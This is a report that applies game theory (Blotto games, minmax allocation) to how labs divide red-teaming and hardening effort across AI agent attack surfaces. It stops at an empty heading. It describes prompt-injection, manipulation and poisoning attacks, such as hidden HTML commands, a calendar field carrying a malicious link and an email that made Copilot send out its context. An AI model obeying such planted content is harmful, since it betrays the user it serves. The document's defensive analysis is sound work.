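# Dividing red-teaming and defensive effort across the attack surfaces of AI agents

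## The problem of dividing effort across an agent's attack surfaces

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks on someone's behalf. This report uses that description for language models with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account, a programming environment or a payment service. The agent runs in a loop. It takes in an observation, such as a web page or the output of a tool, and returns an action, such as a click or a command. The action changes the page or the file, and the changed state becomes the next observation. Many agents also keep a memory from one session to the next.

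Strangers write much of what an agent reads, and a language model receives the contents of a web page in the same form as its user's instructions, as text, with no reliable boundary between them. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which runs agents on copies of six well-known websites, gives the example of a calendar event. An attacker with no access to the model uses the event's location field to plant an instruction to follow a malicious link. When the user asks for details of the event, the agent reads the field and either follows the link or continues with the task.

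An attack surface is a route by which an attacker can influence an agent, such as a text box, web content, tool outputs, stored memory or training data. Tools make a successful attack more harmful, because a fooled agent can take actions such as forwarding an inbox, while a fooled chatbot only writes something wrong. Practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send messages out. An ordinary email assistant has all three. Memory adds a different problem, because a false premise can stay in storage and shape decisions long after its source is gone.

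The defender (the lab that builds the agent, or the company that runs it) has to guard many routes of attack with limited effort, while the attacker may need only one. Researchers in military and security economics have long studied how to divide such effort, but the question is fairly new for AI agents.

### Six classes of attack

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) covers the broadest range of attack routes. It defines a "trap" as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an agent that comes across it, and sorts traps by the part of the system they attack.

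- Content injection traps target perception. An attacker puts a command where the agent's parser will find it and a human reader will not, for example an HTML comment with an order to summarize the page as a five-star review of some product.
- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, and they need no overt command. A seller fills a page with phrases like "the industry-standard solution", and the agent's summary of the market tilts toward that seller.
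- Cognitive state traps target memory and learning. An attacker uploads a document full of fabricated records to a company wiki that the agent indexes, and the agent later retrieves them as fact.
- Behavioral control traps target action. In one reported case a single crafted email led Microsoft's M365 Copilot to send its entire privileged context to an address that the attacker controlled.
- Systemic traps target many agents at once. A fake financial report could start a sell-off among trading agents, each reacting to the sales of the others.
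- Human-in-the-loop traps turn the agent against the person supervising it. Invisible text on a page has led AI summarizers to repeat ransomware commands as if they were steps for fixing a problem, ready for the user to follow.

Three plainer terms cover the first four kinds of trap. Prompt injection means instructions planted in content the agent reads, which it follows as if they came from its user. Most content injection and behavioral control traps are prompt injections. Manipulation means content that distorts the agent's reasoning through framing, false authority or persuasion, without giving it a command. Poisoning means corrupting what an agent learns from or remembers, including training data, feedback, and the retrieval stores and memories that cognitive state traps target.

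The classes overlap. Matija Franklin, one of the authors, called the attack surface "combinatorial" in remarks in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, because an attacker can chain traps or spread one across several agents. A poisoned memory entry, for instance, can carry an injected instruction. Effort against one class may therefore help against another, or may leave a gap where the two meet.

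Some classes are also better understood than others. Franklin and colleagues describe some content injection and behavioral control traps as better understood, and systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical. Franklin has also said that every type has a documented proof of concept. The two statements are compatible, but a proof of concept shows only that an attack can work. Someone dividing up effort also wants to know how often it works, how much it harms the victim, and how much a given defense would change that harm.

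### Hardening, red-teaming and their costs

Hardening is effort that lowers the chance that an attack on a surface succeeds. A lab can train the model on examples of attacks, filter sources before the agent reads them, or run a classifier over incoming text. Some defenses, called shared layers here, protect several surfaces. For example, if an agent can send email only to approved addresses, an attacker can't make it forward the inbox to their own address, whether the malicious instruction arrived through a web page, a tool or an old memory.

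Red-teaming is attacking one's own system to find out where and how easily it fails. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sahil and colleagues, reports exploratory red-teaming of agents in a live laboratory environment, where they had persistent memory, email accounts, Discord access and a file system. Such work reveals an agent's weaknesses but doesn't fix them, though the distinction is less clear when a lab trains the model on the attacks its red team found. It helps only if somebody then hardens a surface that they would otherwise have neglected. A defender therefore has to divide effort between finding weaknesses and fixing them, as well as among surfaces. Finding them currently lags behind, as many of the trap categories have no standard benchmark.

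The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The term can also refer to partial success, so reported rates need careful reading. Franklin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's full goal in far fewer.

Specialist time and compute are both limited. A researcher working on memory poisoning has less time for web injection, and the compute used for adversarial training and automated attacks has other uses. Defenses can also burden the user. A classifier that inspects every page delays every step of a long task, and a model trained to resist instructions in what it reads will sometimes refuse a legitimate request, such as filling in a form according to its printed instructions. The Frontier Model Forum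 points to similar drawbacks in access controls. Granting a permission for one task and revoking it afterwards is safer, but it fits badly with the recurring chores that people want agents for, such as updating a calendar from the inbox each day. Asking the user to confirm each risky step becomes less effective when tired users approve steps without checking.

Formal models combine all of these resources into a single number, the budget. This is a simplification, because there is no fixed way to convert an engineer's week into milliseconds of latency, and a lab could have plenty of compute but far too few people.

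### The vocabulary of allocation games

The classic model of divided effort is the Blotto game, in which two sides simultaneously divide fixed budgets over several contests and the larger commitment wins each one. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950) describes Colonel Blotto and an enemy splitting their forces among hills of different value. Blotto gains a hill's value if his force there is larger, loses that value if the enemy's is larger, and gets nothing from a tie. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

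Suppose each side has 30 units and there are three hills of equal value. If Blotto always places 10 on each, an enemy who knows this can send 15, 15 and 0 and take two hills. Other fixed divisions do no better, because the enemy can abandon the hill Blotto holds most strongly and send more units than he did to each of the other two.

The solution is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Gross and Wagner describe one geometrically. Blotto draws a triangle with one side for each hill, inscribes a circle in it and raises a hemisphere over the circle. He picks a point at random on the hemisphere and projects it straight down onto the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, and he divides his force in proportion to their areas. With equal hills and 30 units, the force on any one hill is equally likely to be anything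 from 0 to 20, so an enemy who sends 15 to a hill wins it three times in four. Sending 15, 15 and 0 now wins one and a half hills on average, which is an even share, and no other division wins more.

When both sides play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes their pair of strategies an equilibrium. Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game secures a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the strategy's probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw.

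The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the game in 1921 and solved it for equal budgets and three equal battlefields. Gross and Wagner, working at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, gave the colonel his name and solved every two-battlefield case. Their result remained the state of the art for over fifty years, until the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equal battlefields in 2006. Much of the later work uses the General Lotto game, a variant that can be solved in closed form because each player only has to stay within budget on average.

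After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, researchers developed a separate line of models in which the two sides move in sequence. In a Blotto game, both sides move simultaneously, so neither sees the other's division before choosing its own. In a sequential attacker–defender game, the defender allocates first and the attacker sees the allocation before choosing a target. For example, an attacker can see the barriers a government has put around a building. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, set out such a model with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, and Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) published the theory in a journal article with the same main title.

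In Bier's model, the attacker picks the one target where the value of success multiplied by its probability is highest. The defender knows how much it would lose if each target were successfully attacked, but has only a probability distribution over how much the attacker values each one. The game need not be zero-sum, because the two sides can value the same target differently. A famous monument may be worth more to a terrorist than the damage would suggest, and a thief after credit card numbers may ignore a surface that greatly worries the lab. The targets can be cities, but Bier notes that they can also be different types of attack against a single asset, which is the reading that fits an AI agent.

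*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) proved that, at least under the standard assumptions, the sequential game always has a simple equilibrium without randomization, in which the defender minimizes the most that the attacker can obtain. When both sides value the targets alike, this is the minmax allocation, the division of effort that makes the largest remaining loss on any surface as small as possible. The models also show displacement, the shift of attacks from a hardened target to a softer one. Displacement requires an adaptive adversary, an attacker who changes method or target in response to the defenses.

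Commitment is an intermediate case between seeing everything and seeing nothing. One side fixes a strategy in advance, possibly a random one, and lets the opponent know it. For example, a company can announce random inspections without revealing which day the inspector will come.

*Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, a survey by Kovenock and Roberson (2010), draws two further distinctions. The first is how much chance affects each contest. In a Blotto game, the side with more soldiers on a hill always takes it, whereas in a "lottery" contest each side's probability of winning equals its share of the total resources committed, so 10 units against 30 still win a quarter of the time. Attacks on language models look more like the lottery, since the same injection may fail nine times and work on the tenth. The second distinction is what counts as losing. A Blotto player's score is the total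 across all the hills, but the defender of a weakest-link system loses as soon as an attacker breaches any one surface. An agent holding a single valuable secret is close to that case.

### A small numerical example

This example uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. A lab has 30 units of hardening effort and three surfaces to protect. The damage L is 100 for a successful prompt injection, 50 for a successful poisoning and 20 for a successful manipulation.

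Each surface also has a success curve, which gives the probability that an attack succeeds as a function of the hardening effort x spent there. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) likewise makes the success probability depend on the money spent at a target and a parameter for how cost-effective that spending is. Here the curve is exp(−x/c), where c measures how hard the surface is to protect. With no hardening, every attack succeeds, and each additional c units of effort cut the probability to about 37% of its previous level. The value of c is 10 for injection and manipulation and 20 for poisoning, so a given reduction takes twice as much effort on poisoning as on either of the other two.

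The remaining loss on a surface is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds. Suppose the lab splits its budget equally, 10 units to each surface.

| Surface | Damage L | c | Effort x | Success probability | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.37 | 36.8 |
| Poisoning | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0.61 | 30.3 |
| Manipulation | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.37 | 7.4 |

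Dividing effort equally leaves much more risk on some surfaces than on others. An attacker who sees the split, and who values the damage as the lab does, will attack through injection and can expect to cause a loss of 36.8. Moving one unit of effort from manipulation to injection would reduce that loss to 33.3, while raising the remaining loss on manipulation to only 8.1. Equal division is therefore a poor response to this attacker, though it is easy to justify.

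An attacker who instead tries every surface once inflicts average damage of 74.5, the sum of the last column. The lab would then care more about the total than about the largest entry. If the three attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 84%, which is what matters for a weakest-link system.

The best division also depends on the shape of the curve. In the three-hill game with equal forces, Gross and Wagner found that Blotto should send everything to one hill when it is worth more than the other two together. Injection would be such a hill, since it is worth 100 and the other surfaces together are worth 70. But on the smooth curves of the example, each unit of effort put into injection achieves less than the one before it, and at some point the next unit does more good on another surface.

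The example is heavily simplified. It assumes that the lab already knows every L and every c, which red-teaming is supposed to find out, and that no shared layer connects the surfaces. It also omits systemic and human-in-the-loop traps, because there is too little evidence to draw even a rough curve for them.

### Five positions

Given a budget like this one, there are five main answers to how the lab should use it.

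- Equalize the remaining risk: spend so that no defended surface offers an attacker more than another, because an attacker who can look around will take the best offer.
- Concentrate: put most of the effort into a few surfaces, or into one shared layer, where a unit of effort prevents the most damage.
- Keep the allocation secret: hide or randomize the division, so that the attacker cannot aim at the weak spot.
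- Announce the allocation: let attackers see the defenses, so that strong ones deter them or steer them toward targets where they do less harm.
- Respond after attacks: hold effort back until real attacks reveal which surface needs it.

The disagreement is largely about facts. The case for equalizing depends heavily on whether attackers switch surfaces when they meet resistance or keep using the one technique they know. Secrecy depends on whether attackers can see how a lab has divided its effort, and it helps little if a few hundred low-effort probes reveal the weak spot anyway. Concentration depends on how steeply each success curve falls and whether a shared layer holds against attackers who have studied it. Announcement depends on what attackers want, since a visible defense can steer them somewhere harmless only if they find that place attractive. Waiting depends on how soon a lab notices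 an attack, how fast it can repair the surface, and how much damage the first successful attack does. All five positions depend to some degree on whether red-teaming can identify the weakest surface before an attacker does.

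## The case for equalizing the remaining risk

An attacker who can see a lab's defenses will choose the surface with the largest expected damage, so further effort on any other surface prevents nothing. In the equal split of the numerical example, the ten units spent on manipulation cut the remaining loss there from 20 to 7.4. But the attacker could expect 36.8 from prompt injection and would have ignored manipulation even at 20, so those ten units did not reduce the lab's loss. About six of the ten units spent on poisoning were useful, because they brought that surface below injection, but the other four made no difference.

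This argument assumes an informed attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. Security researchers usually defend that assumption as prudent, whether or not it describes every attacker. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) point out in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that al Qaeda instructed its operatives to gather information about their targets. They conclude that a defender should expect terrorists to have all the information they need and to use their limited resources to maximize damage.

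The usual alternative is to estimate the probability of each kind of attack and plan around it, as an engineer does with pump failures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that this method doesn't suit terrorists, who research their options before choosing one. A lab would face the same problem if it found in its logs that nine in ten attacks were prompt injections and hardened its agent against injection in response. Attackers chose that mix when facing the old defenses, and the new defenses would give them a reason to change it.

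### Deriving the rule

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, starts from a baseline case in which resources spent on one site have no effect on any other. Powell then relaxes the baseline in several ways, for instance by adding border defenses that protect every site at once. The baseline fits an agent whose surfaces each have their own defenses and share no defensive layer.

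A surface's success curve is p(x), and the attacker picks the surface where L × p(x) is largest. W is the lowest level to which the lab can reduce that maximum.

In the minmax allocation, every defended surface has the same remaining loss, W, and every undefended surface has a loss of at most W. Suppose a defended surface had a remaining loss below W. The lab could take a little effort from it, keeping its loss below W, and spread that effort across all the surfaces at W. Their losses would fall, so the largest remaining loss would be less than W, which contradicts the assumption that W was the lowest level possible. An undefended surface keeps its full damage L, which can't exceed W because W is the largest loss on any surface.

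The idea dates back to at least 1966, when Cohen, in *An attack‐defense game with matrix strategies*, used what he called Dresher's "No Soft-Spot" principle to solve a game in which both sides divide several types of resources among targets. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, credit Dresher with similar principles for games with simultaneous moves. Dresher assumed that a target always holds if it has more units of defense than of attack. Shan and Zhuang proved a version for a sequential game in which hardening lowers the probability of a successful attack but never brings it to zero.

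They also applied it to 47 US urban areas, using estimates of each area's expected property loss from terrorism and the $675 million in federal grants the areas received in 2004. In one illustration, the attacker has an 80% chance of being strategic and otherwise strikes New York or Chicago out of habit. The best division gives New York $298 million, Chicago $171 million, three other cities between $49 million and $100 million each, and Philadelphia about $0.5 million. The other 41 areas get nothing. The remaining loss is then $20.9 million in each of the six defended cities, a little above the $18 million at stake in Boston, the most valuable undefended area. The government actually gave New York $47 million and gave $7 million to Fresno, which had an expected property loss of $0.2 million.

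The comparison doesn't prove the grants were wrong, since Shan and Zhuang had to assume how much protection a dollar buys. When they made spending five times as effective, the best plan against a fully strategic attacker covered 25 areas instead of six, and when they made it a hundred times as effective, the plan covered all 47. When protection is cheap, the remaining risk at the most valuable targets quickly falls to that of the next most valuable, so the best plan spreads money across more areas.

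The same equalization appears in models with a different kind of defense. In *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) model a defender who protects tanks with certain probabilities and an attacker who sees those probabilities before sending drones against the tanks. The attacker loses something when a drone meets a protected tank. The solution sets the protection so that the attacker expects the same payoff from every tank. Iqbal and colleagues warn that, in all models of this type, the difference between moving first and moving simultaneously can disappear if the attacker observes the defense only vaguely or the defender doesn't stick to it.

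### Solving the example

The lab has 30 units of effort. L is 100 for injection, 50 for poisoning and 20 for manipulation, and c is 10, 20 and 10 respectively. The easiest way to find the minmax allocation is to start with no hardening and spend the budget gradually, always on whichever surface is currently worst.

1. At first only injection deserves effort. Bringing it down from 100 to 50, the level of poisoning, takes 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 units.
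2. From then on injection and poisoning have to fall together. Poisoning takes twice as much effort for the same proportional reduction, so each further unit is split one third to injection and two thirds to poisoning. The remaining 23.1 units become 7.7 for injection and 15.4 for poisoning.
3. Both surfaces now stand at 50 × exp(−23.1/30), which is 23.2. Manipulation, with no defense at all, stands at 20. It is still the least attractive surface, so it gets nothing.

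The final division gives 14.6 units of effort to injection, 15.4 to poisoning and none to manipulation. An attacker who sees this division can expect to inflict damage of 23.2, compared with 36.8 under the equal split.

Manipulation receives effort only after the other two surfaces have fallen to 20. That takes 10 × ln 5 units on injection and 20 × ln 2.5 on poisoning, a total of 34.4. The lab should then divide each extra unit among injection, poisoning and manipulation in the ratio 1:2:1, so that all three keep falling together.

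For exponential curves, each defended surface receives effort x = c × ln(L/W), where W is set so that the efforts add up to the budget. Shan and Zhuang give a more general form of this formula.

Spending and attack success rates can differ across surfaces even when the remaining loss is equal. Poisoning does half as much damage as injection but gets slightly more effort because it is harder to protect against. Under the minmax allocation, an attack succeeds 23% of the time through injection, 46% of the time through poisoning, and every time through manipulation. Someone who saw only these percentages would probably tell the lab to work on manipulation next, which would help an attacker who could see the defenses.

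### Why a fixed allocation is enough

The Colonel Blotto game is hard to play and to solve because Blotto has to randomize. The forces in every random draw must add up to his budget, so, as Paarporn and Marden explain, he can't choose the distribution for each hill separately.

In the sequential game, the attacker sees the division, so the defender gains nothing by being unpredictable. Powell proved in 2009 that the defender plays the same fixed allocation in every equilibrium and that, except in special cases, the attacker's reply is also unique. At the minmax allocation, an attacker can do no better than W, no matter how long they study the defenses. The lab only has to find the lowest level its resources allow, which is an ordinary optimization problem.

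The shape of the success curves also counts against randomizing. On a Blotto hill, one extra soldier can turn a certain loss into a certain win, so surprise is valuable. The example's curves are smooth and have diminishing returns, so steady effort works better than irregular effort. A lab that puts 10 units on injection every month lets 37% of attacks through. If it alternates at random between 0 and 20 units, an average of 57% get through, even though the attackers never know which month they are in.

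*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2026) shows more exactly when a fixed allocation is enough. In its model, the two sides play a further game on each battlefield once the soldiers are in place. For an AI agent, this could be a game in which the attacker chooses wording and the defender chooses a filter. A fixed division of soldiers forms part of an equilibrium if only the defender has soldiers to divide, only the worst battlefield counts, and payoffs change smoothly with the number of soldiers. Such an equilibrium may not exist if both sides divide soldiers, or if losses are summed across battlefields.

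Powell's result also covers attackers who value the targets differently from the defender. Even a lab that particularly fears poisoning should minimize the most that the attacker can gain, measured by the attacker's own values, rather than spend extra on that threat regardless of what the attacker prefers.

Suppose the lab has divided its effort so that the attacker gains equally from every defended surface, and it then shifts some effort between surfaces. At least one surface now has less effort than before, so the attacker's gain there rises above the old level. The attacker will go to a weakened surface, where the lab loses more than it would have lost on that surface before the shift. The shift therefore can't help the lab, provided that the attacker was previously choosing, among the tied surfaces, the one where the lab lost least.

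Powell shows that in equilibrium, an attacker who finds several surfaces equally attractive chooses the one the lab least wants to protect. This is because the lab can easily break the tie. If the attacker were about to choose the surface the lab most wanted to protect, a tiny amount of extra effort there would make another surface slightly more attractive. The main difficulty is that the lab has to know what the attacker values, and an extortionist and a rival company may want quite different things from the same agent.

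### An attacker with fixed habits

Many attackers don't study the defenses. For example, a script might work through a list of published attacks and try each of the three surfaces a third of the time, whatever the lab does. Against such an attacker, the lab should minimize the average remaining loss and ignore the largest. It should shift effort between surfaces until the last unit prevents the same amount of damage on each, because until then it can prevent more damage by moving a unit from one surface to another.

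For the example, this gives 18.5 units to injection, 9.2 to poisoning and 2.4 to manipulation, and the average loss per attack is 21.1. The remaining loss on poisoning is 31.6, twice as high as on the other two surfaces, because protecting it takes twice as much effort. This hardly matters against the script, which uses poisoning in only a third of its attacks, but an adaptive attacker would use it every time and cause a loss of 31.6 per attack.

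| Allocation | Effort on injection, poisoning, manipulation | Remaining losses | Loss from an adaptive attacker | Average loss from a fixed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10, 10, 10 | 36.8, 30.3, 7.4 | 36.8 | 24.8 |
| In proportion to damage | 17.6, 8.8, 3.5 | 17.1, 32.2, 14.1 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| Best against a fixed attacker | 18.5, 9.2, 2.4 | 15.8, 31.6, 15.8 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| Minmax | 14.6, 15.4, 0 | 23.2, 23.2, 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

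The second row follows a common rule of thumb, which is to spend on each surface in proportion to what is at stake there. It happens to do well against the script here, but an adaptive attacker gets 32.2. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved a similar problem in *Nature plays with dice*, with linear effects of spending instead of curved ones. They found that the best policy against chance is to focus on the sites where spending has the greatest impact, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread resources to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matched the proportional division that they describe as common practice.

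The last row of the table gives the main reason to plan for an adaptive attacker even when many attackers are not adaptive. If the lab chooses the minmax allocation but faces the script, it loses 22.1 on average when it could have lost 21.1. If it plans for the script but faces an adaptive attacker, it loses 31.6 when it could have lost 23.2. The second mistake adds about eight times as much loss as the first, so the minmax allocation is better when the chance of an adaptive attacker exceeds about 11%.

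When at least 25% of attackers are adaptive, no other division of the 30 units does better than the minmax allocation either. Moving one unit of that allocation from poisoning to injection lowers the average loss from the script by roughly 0.4 but raises the loss from an adaptive attacker by about 1.2. The move therefore reduces the overall average loss only if scripts are more than three times as common as adaptive attackers.

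Shan and Zhuang found the same asymmetry in their 47 urban areas. They compared a government that wrongly believes the attacker is strategic with one that wrongly believes the attacker has fixed habits. In their main cases, an attacker with fixed habits divides attacks evenly among the most valuable cities, and the number of cities ranges from one to all 47. Planning for a strategic attacker gave the lower expected loss in every case, as long as the chance that the attacker had fixed habits stayed below 73%. When they varied the budget between zero and $2 billion, that threshold never fell below 58%, though they report that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases.

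These comparisons assume that the defender knows the fixed attacker's habits, but a lab often doesn't. If the attacker spends most of its attempts on a surface the lab expected it to use rarely, the allocation designed for that attacker loses its small advantage. The minmax allocation caps the expected loss per attack at 23.2 whatever the attacker's habits are.

### When one breach is enough

So far we have assumed that each attack targets one surface and causes damage specific to that surface. Some agents are closer to a weakest-link system, where a breach of any surface can lead to the same loss. One example is an agent holding a signing key that a thief could use to empty the company's accounts. The attacker may also have limited resources to divide among surfaces, such as researchers' time or the number of attempts they can make before someone notices.

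Paarporn and Marden give a formula for this case. The defender has budget X, the attacker has budget Y, and there are n surfaces. It is a General Lotto game, and the attacker breaches a surface by committing more to it than the defender did. In equilibrium, the probability that the defender holds every surface is

- 1 − nY/(2X), if X is at least nY;
- X/(2nY), if X is less than nY.

With X = 6 and Y = 1, security holds with probability 0.75 on three surfaces, 0.5 on six and 0.25 on twelve. In an ordinary General Lotto game with the same budgets, where the defender's score is the share of the total value it holds, the defender would expect about 92% regardless of the number of surfaces. Needing to hold all n surfaces has the same effect as facing an attacker with n times the budget. To keep the probability at 0.75, the defender would need 6 units for three surfaces, 12 for six and 24 for twelve.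 Each new tool or data source that gives outsiders another way to reach the key therefore increases the budget needed to maintain the same security, even if it is no weaker than the existing ones.

These numbers come from the equilibrium strategies, in which the defender draws one amount at random and places it on every surface. With three surfaces, the amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, so it averages 2 per surface and 6 in total. Placing more on one surface than on another would waste the extra, because the attacker needs to get through only the less defended one.

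The attacker knows that all three surfaces have the same protection, so if the larger of two attacks fails, the smaller one will too. The attacker therefore puts everything on one surface. Each unit used there, up to 4, adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so an attacker with an average budget of 1 unit can't succeed more than 25% of the time.

The attacker has to choose the surface at random, since a defender that knew the target would spend its whole budget there. *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games* (Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden, 2023) gives explicit strategies for a related problem, in which a network link works only if the defender holds both of its ends. A single link is a weakest-link system with two surfaces, and the paper's result for it agrees with the formula. In the paper's solutions for larger networks, the defender still makes one draw for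 the whole network, but divides it among the nodes in proportion to the number of links each has.

Kovenock and Roberson (2018), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, also found a similar "guerrilla warfare" pattern of attack in every equilibrium of their model. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* reports experiments in which people played such games. When the larger commitment always won, attackers struck at most one target with a random level of force, as the theory predicts. They did the same when the larger commitment only had better odds of winning, even though the theory says they should then attack every target. Attacks on language models look more like this second version, so attackers may still concentrate on one target even where the equilibrium that first explained this behavior doesn't apply.

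Randomization returns here because both sides now commit resources and the larger commitment wins outright. If the defender always placed 2 units on each of three surfaces, the attacker could send slightly more than 2 to one of them almost half the time and nothing otherwise, and security would fall from 75% to about 50%. When the defender is badly outmatched, as with twelve surfaces, the random strategy leaves every surface unprotected half the time in order to provide serious protection the other half. No lab would run an agent that way, so the formula is more useful as a guide to how quickly security deteriorates as surfaces multiply. The equal amounts on every surface follow from the same rule as before, applied to surfaces that are all equally damaging and equally easy to protect.

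### Surfaces that barely respond to effort

The most serious objection to equalizing concerns surfaces that are very hard to protect. In the formula x = c × ln(L/W), a surface with a large c tends to receive a lot of effort even though effort achieves little there. A manager could reasonably question giving most of the budget to the team with the weakest results.

Suppose poisoning in the example were five times harder to protect, with c equal to 100 instead of 20. The minmax allocation would then give it 21.0 of the 30 units, leaving 9.0 for injection and none for manipulation. Those 21 units would lower the loss on poisoning only from 50 to 40.5. If the lab moved them to injection and manipulation, it could cut the remaining loss on each to about 10.

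The spending is still correct against an adaptive attacker. However well the lab protected the other two surfaces, the attacker would choose poisoning and expect to inflict 50. Thirty units of hardening can reduce that to 40.5 at best. The reduction is small because the situation is bad, and a different division would only hide that by improving surfaces that nobody was going to attack.

But against the script that tries each surface a third of the time, the minmax allocation now loses 33.7 on average, while the best allocation for that attacker ignores poisoning completely and loses 23.3. Minmax therefore loses 10.4 more against the script and 9.5 less against an adaptive attacker. It is now the better of these two allocations only if the attacker is more likely than not to be adaptive, whereas an 11% chance was enough before. So the objection is partly right, because a lab with a stubborn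 surface needs much better evidence that attackers switch before it equalizes.

In the extreme case, hardening has no effect on poisoning. The lab then needs only 6.9 units to bring the loss from injection down to 50, and the worst loss stays the same however it spends the other 23.1. Even though poisoning is the worst surface, those units do more good on injection and manipulation, where they reduce the harm from attackers who don't compare surfaces before choosing one.

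For a stubborn surface, the lab can also consider reducing the damage L instead of the probability of success. In the earlier case where c is 100, suppose the lab halves the damage from poisoning to 25 by stopping the agent from consulting its long-term memory whenever it makes a payment. With the same 30 units, now divided almost equally between injection and poisoning, the worst remaining loss falls from 40.5 to 21.6. Users would lose some convenience because the agent would no longer remember their usual payees.

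## The case for concentrating effort on a few surfaces or one shared layer

The minmax allocation assumes that the lab knows how much an attacker would gain from each surface and that effort on one surface does nothing for the others. If the lab doesn't know the attacker's gains, there is an argument for defending only a few surfaces, and if effort can carry over between surfaces, there is a separate argument for putting most of it into one defense that covers several.

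### When the lab doesn't know what attackers want

In Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson's model, the defender can only guess what the attacker values but knows that the attacker will see the defenses. For a lab, hardening a surface therefore lowers the chance that an attack there succeeds and raises the chance that the attacker goes somewhere else.

In earlier models, the best plan was often to put everything into defending the most valuable or most vulnerable target. Bier objects that nobody would spend an entire security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, because terrorists may have no access to the virus. Uncertainty about the attacker is a reason to spread effort somewhat, but it doesn't justify defending everything. If one target is worth far less than another and the budget is small, the best plan can leave the lesser target undefended, even when an attack there is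 sure to succeed.

The minmax allocation also assigned no effort to manipulation, but that was because an attacker who shared the lab's values would never have chosen it. In Bier's model, the lab expects a few attackers to choose manipulation, and accepts those losses because the same effort prevents more damage elsewhere. Some successful manipulation attacks therefore don't prove that the lab divided its effort badly. Bier even suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks can be a sign that a defense is working.

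Concentrating effort is hard to defend inside an organization. Bier describes how the US Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the money for state terrorism preparedness grants, and an official in a rural county of Washington state complained of receiving equipment that the county wouldn't use and Seattle needed. A lab that gives every surface a minimum number of engineers makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

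### How a surface can be too secure

Extra protection on a minor surface can do harm even if it costs nothing. Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of attacker, thieves and sellers. Thieves gain five times as much from a successful injection as from a successful manipulation. Sellers, who want the agent to recommend their products, gain twice as much from manipulation, because a marketplace might ban them if it traced an injection back to them. As before, the lab loses 100 from an injection and 20 from a manipulation. It has reduced injection's success probability to 30% and can't lower it further.

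| Success probability of manipulation | Thieves choose | Sellers choose | Lab's expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Injection | Manipulation | 20.0 |
| 16% | Injection | Manipulation | 16.6 |
| 10% | Injection | Injection | 30.0 |

Reducing manipulation's success rate from 50% to 16% helps the lab. At 15% the sellers are indifferent between manipulation and injection, and below that they switch to injection, which does the lab much more damage. A lab that had already reached 10% would gain by weakening its defense against manipulation, even if it couldn't use the freed effort elsewhere.

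In Bier's model, every target, however important, has a point beyond which more protection is excessive, because what matters is its protection relative to that of the other targets. A lab should therefore ask where attackers would go before it pushes the attack success rate on one surface toward zero. The answer depends on what they want and whether they can switch. Some sellers might give up instead, which Bier allows for in an extension where attacking has a cost. Hardening then deters some attackers and deflects others, so protection becomes excessive at a higher level or not at all.

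### Many similar surfaces

An agent may be able to call hundreds of third-party tools, any of which an attacker could subvert. Suppose there are N of them, all alike, each with damage of 100 and c equal to 10. The lab has no fixed budget, and a unit of effort costs it as much as a unit of damage. An attacker will go after one tool, but the lab can't tell which. If it spends x on every tool, the expected damage plus the cost of defense is

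100 × exp(−x/10) + N × x.

With N tools, adding effort to all of them initially prevents damage at a rate of 10 and uses effort at a rate of N. With three tools, the lab should spend 12 units on each and accept an expected loss of 30. With five, it should spend 6.9 on each and accept a loss of 50. With ten or more, it should spend nothing and accept the full loss of 100, because each tool is too unlikely to be the target to justify protecting it.

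Bier calls defending large numbers of individual assets a hopeless task and gives two alternatives. If one target is more likely to be attacked than any other, the defender should act almost as if it were the only target, even if it is worth less than the rest. For an agent, it might be the one tool among hundreds that can make payments. The second alternative is to make attacks in general take more money or effort, for example by verifying the identity of everyone who publishes a tool. When attacks take little of either, raising the requirement makes hardening more worthwhile, because hardening can then lead some attackers to give up. Once attacks take a great deal of money or effort, few are coming anyway, and the lab can spend less on hardening.

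Defending every tool is hopeless only if the lab has to repeat the effort for each one. A defense that takes the same effort for ten tools as for a thousand doesn't have this problem.

### Separate teams

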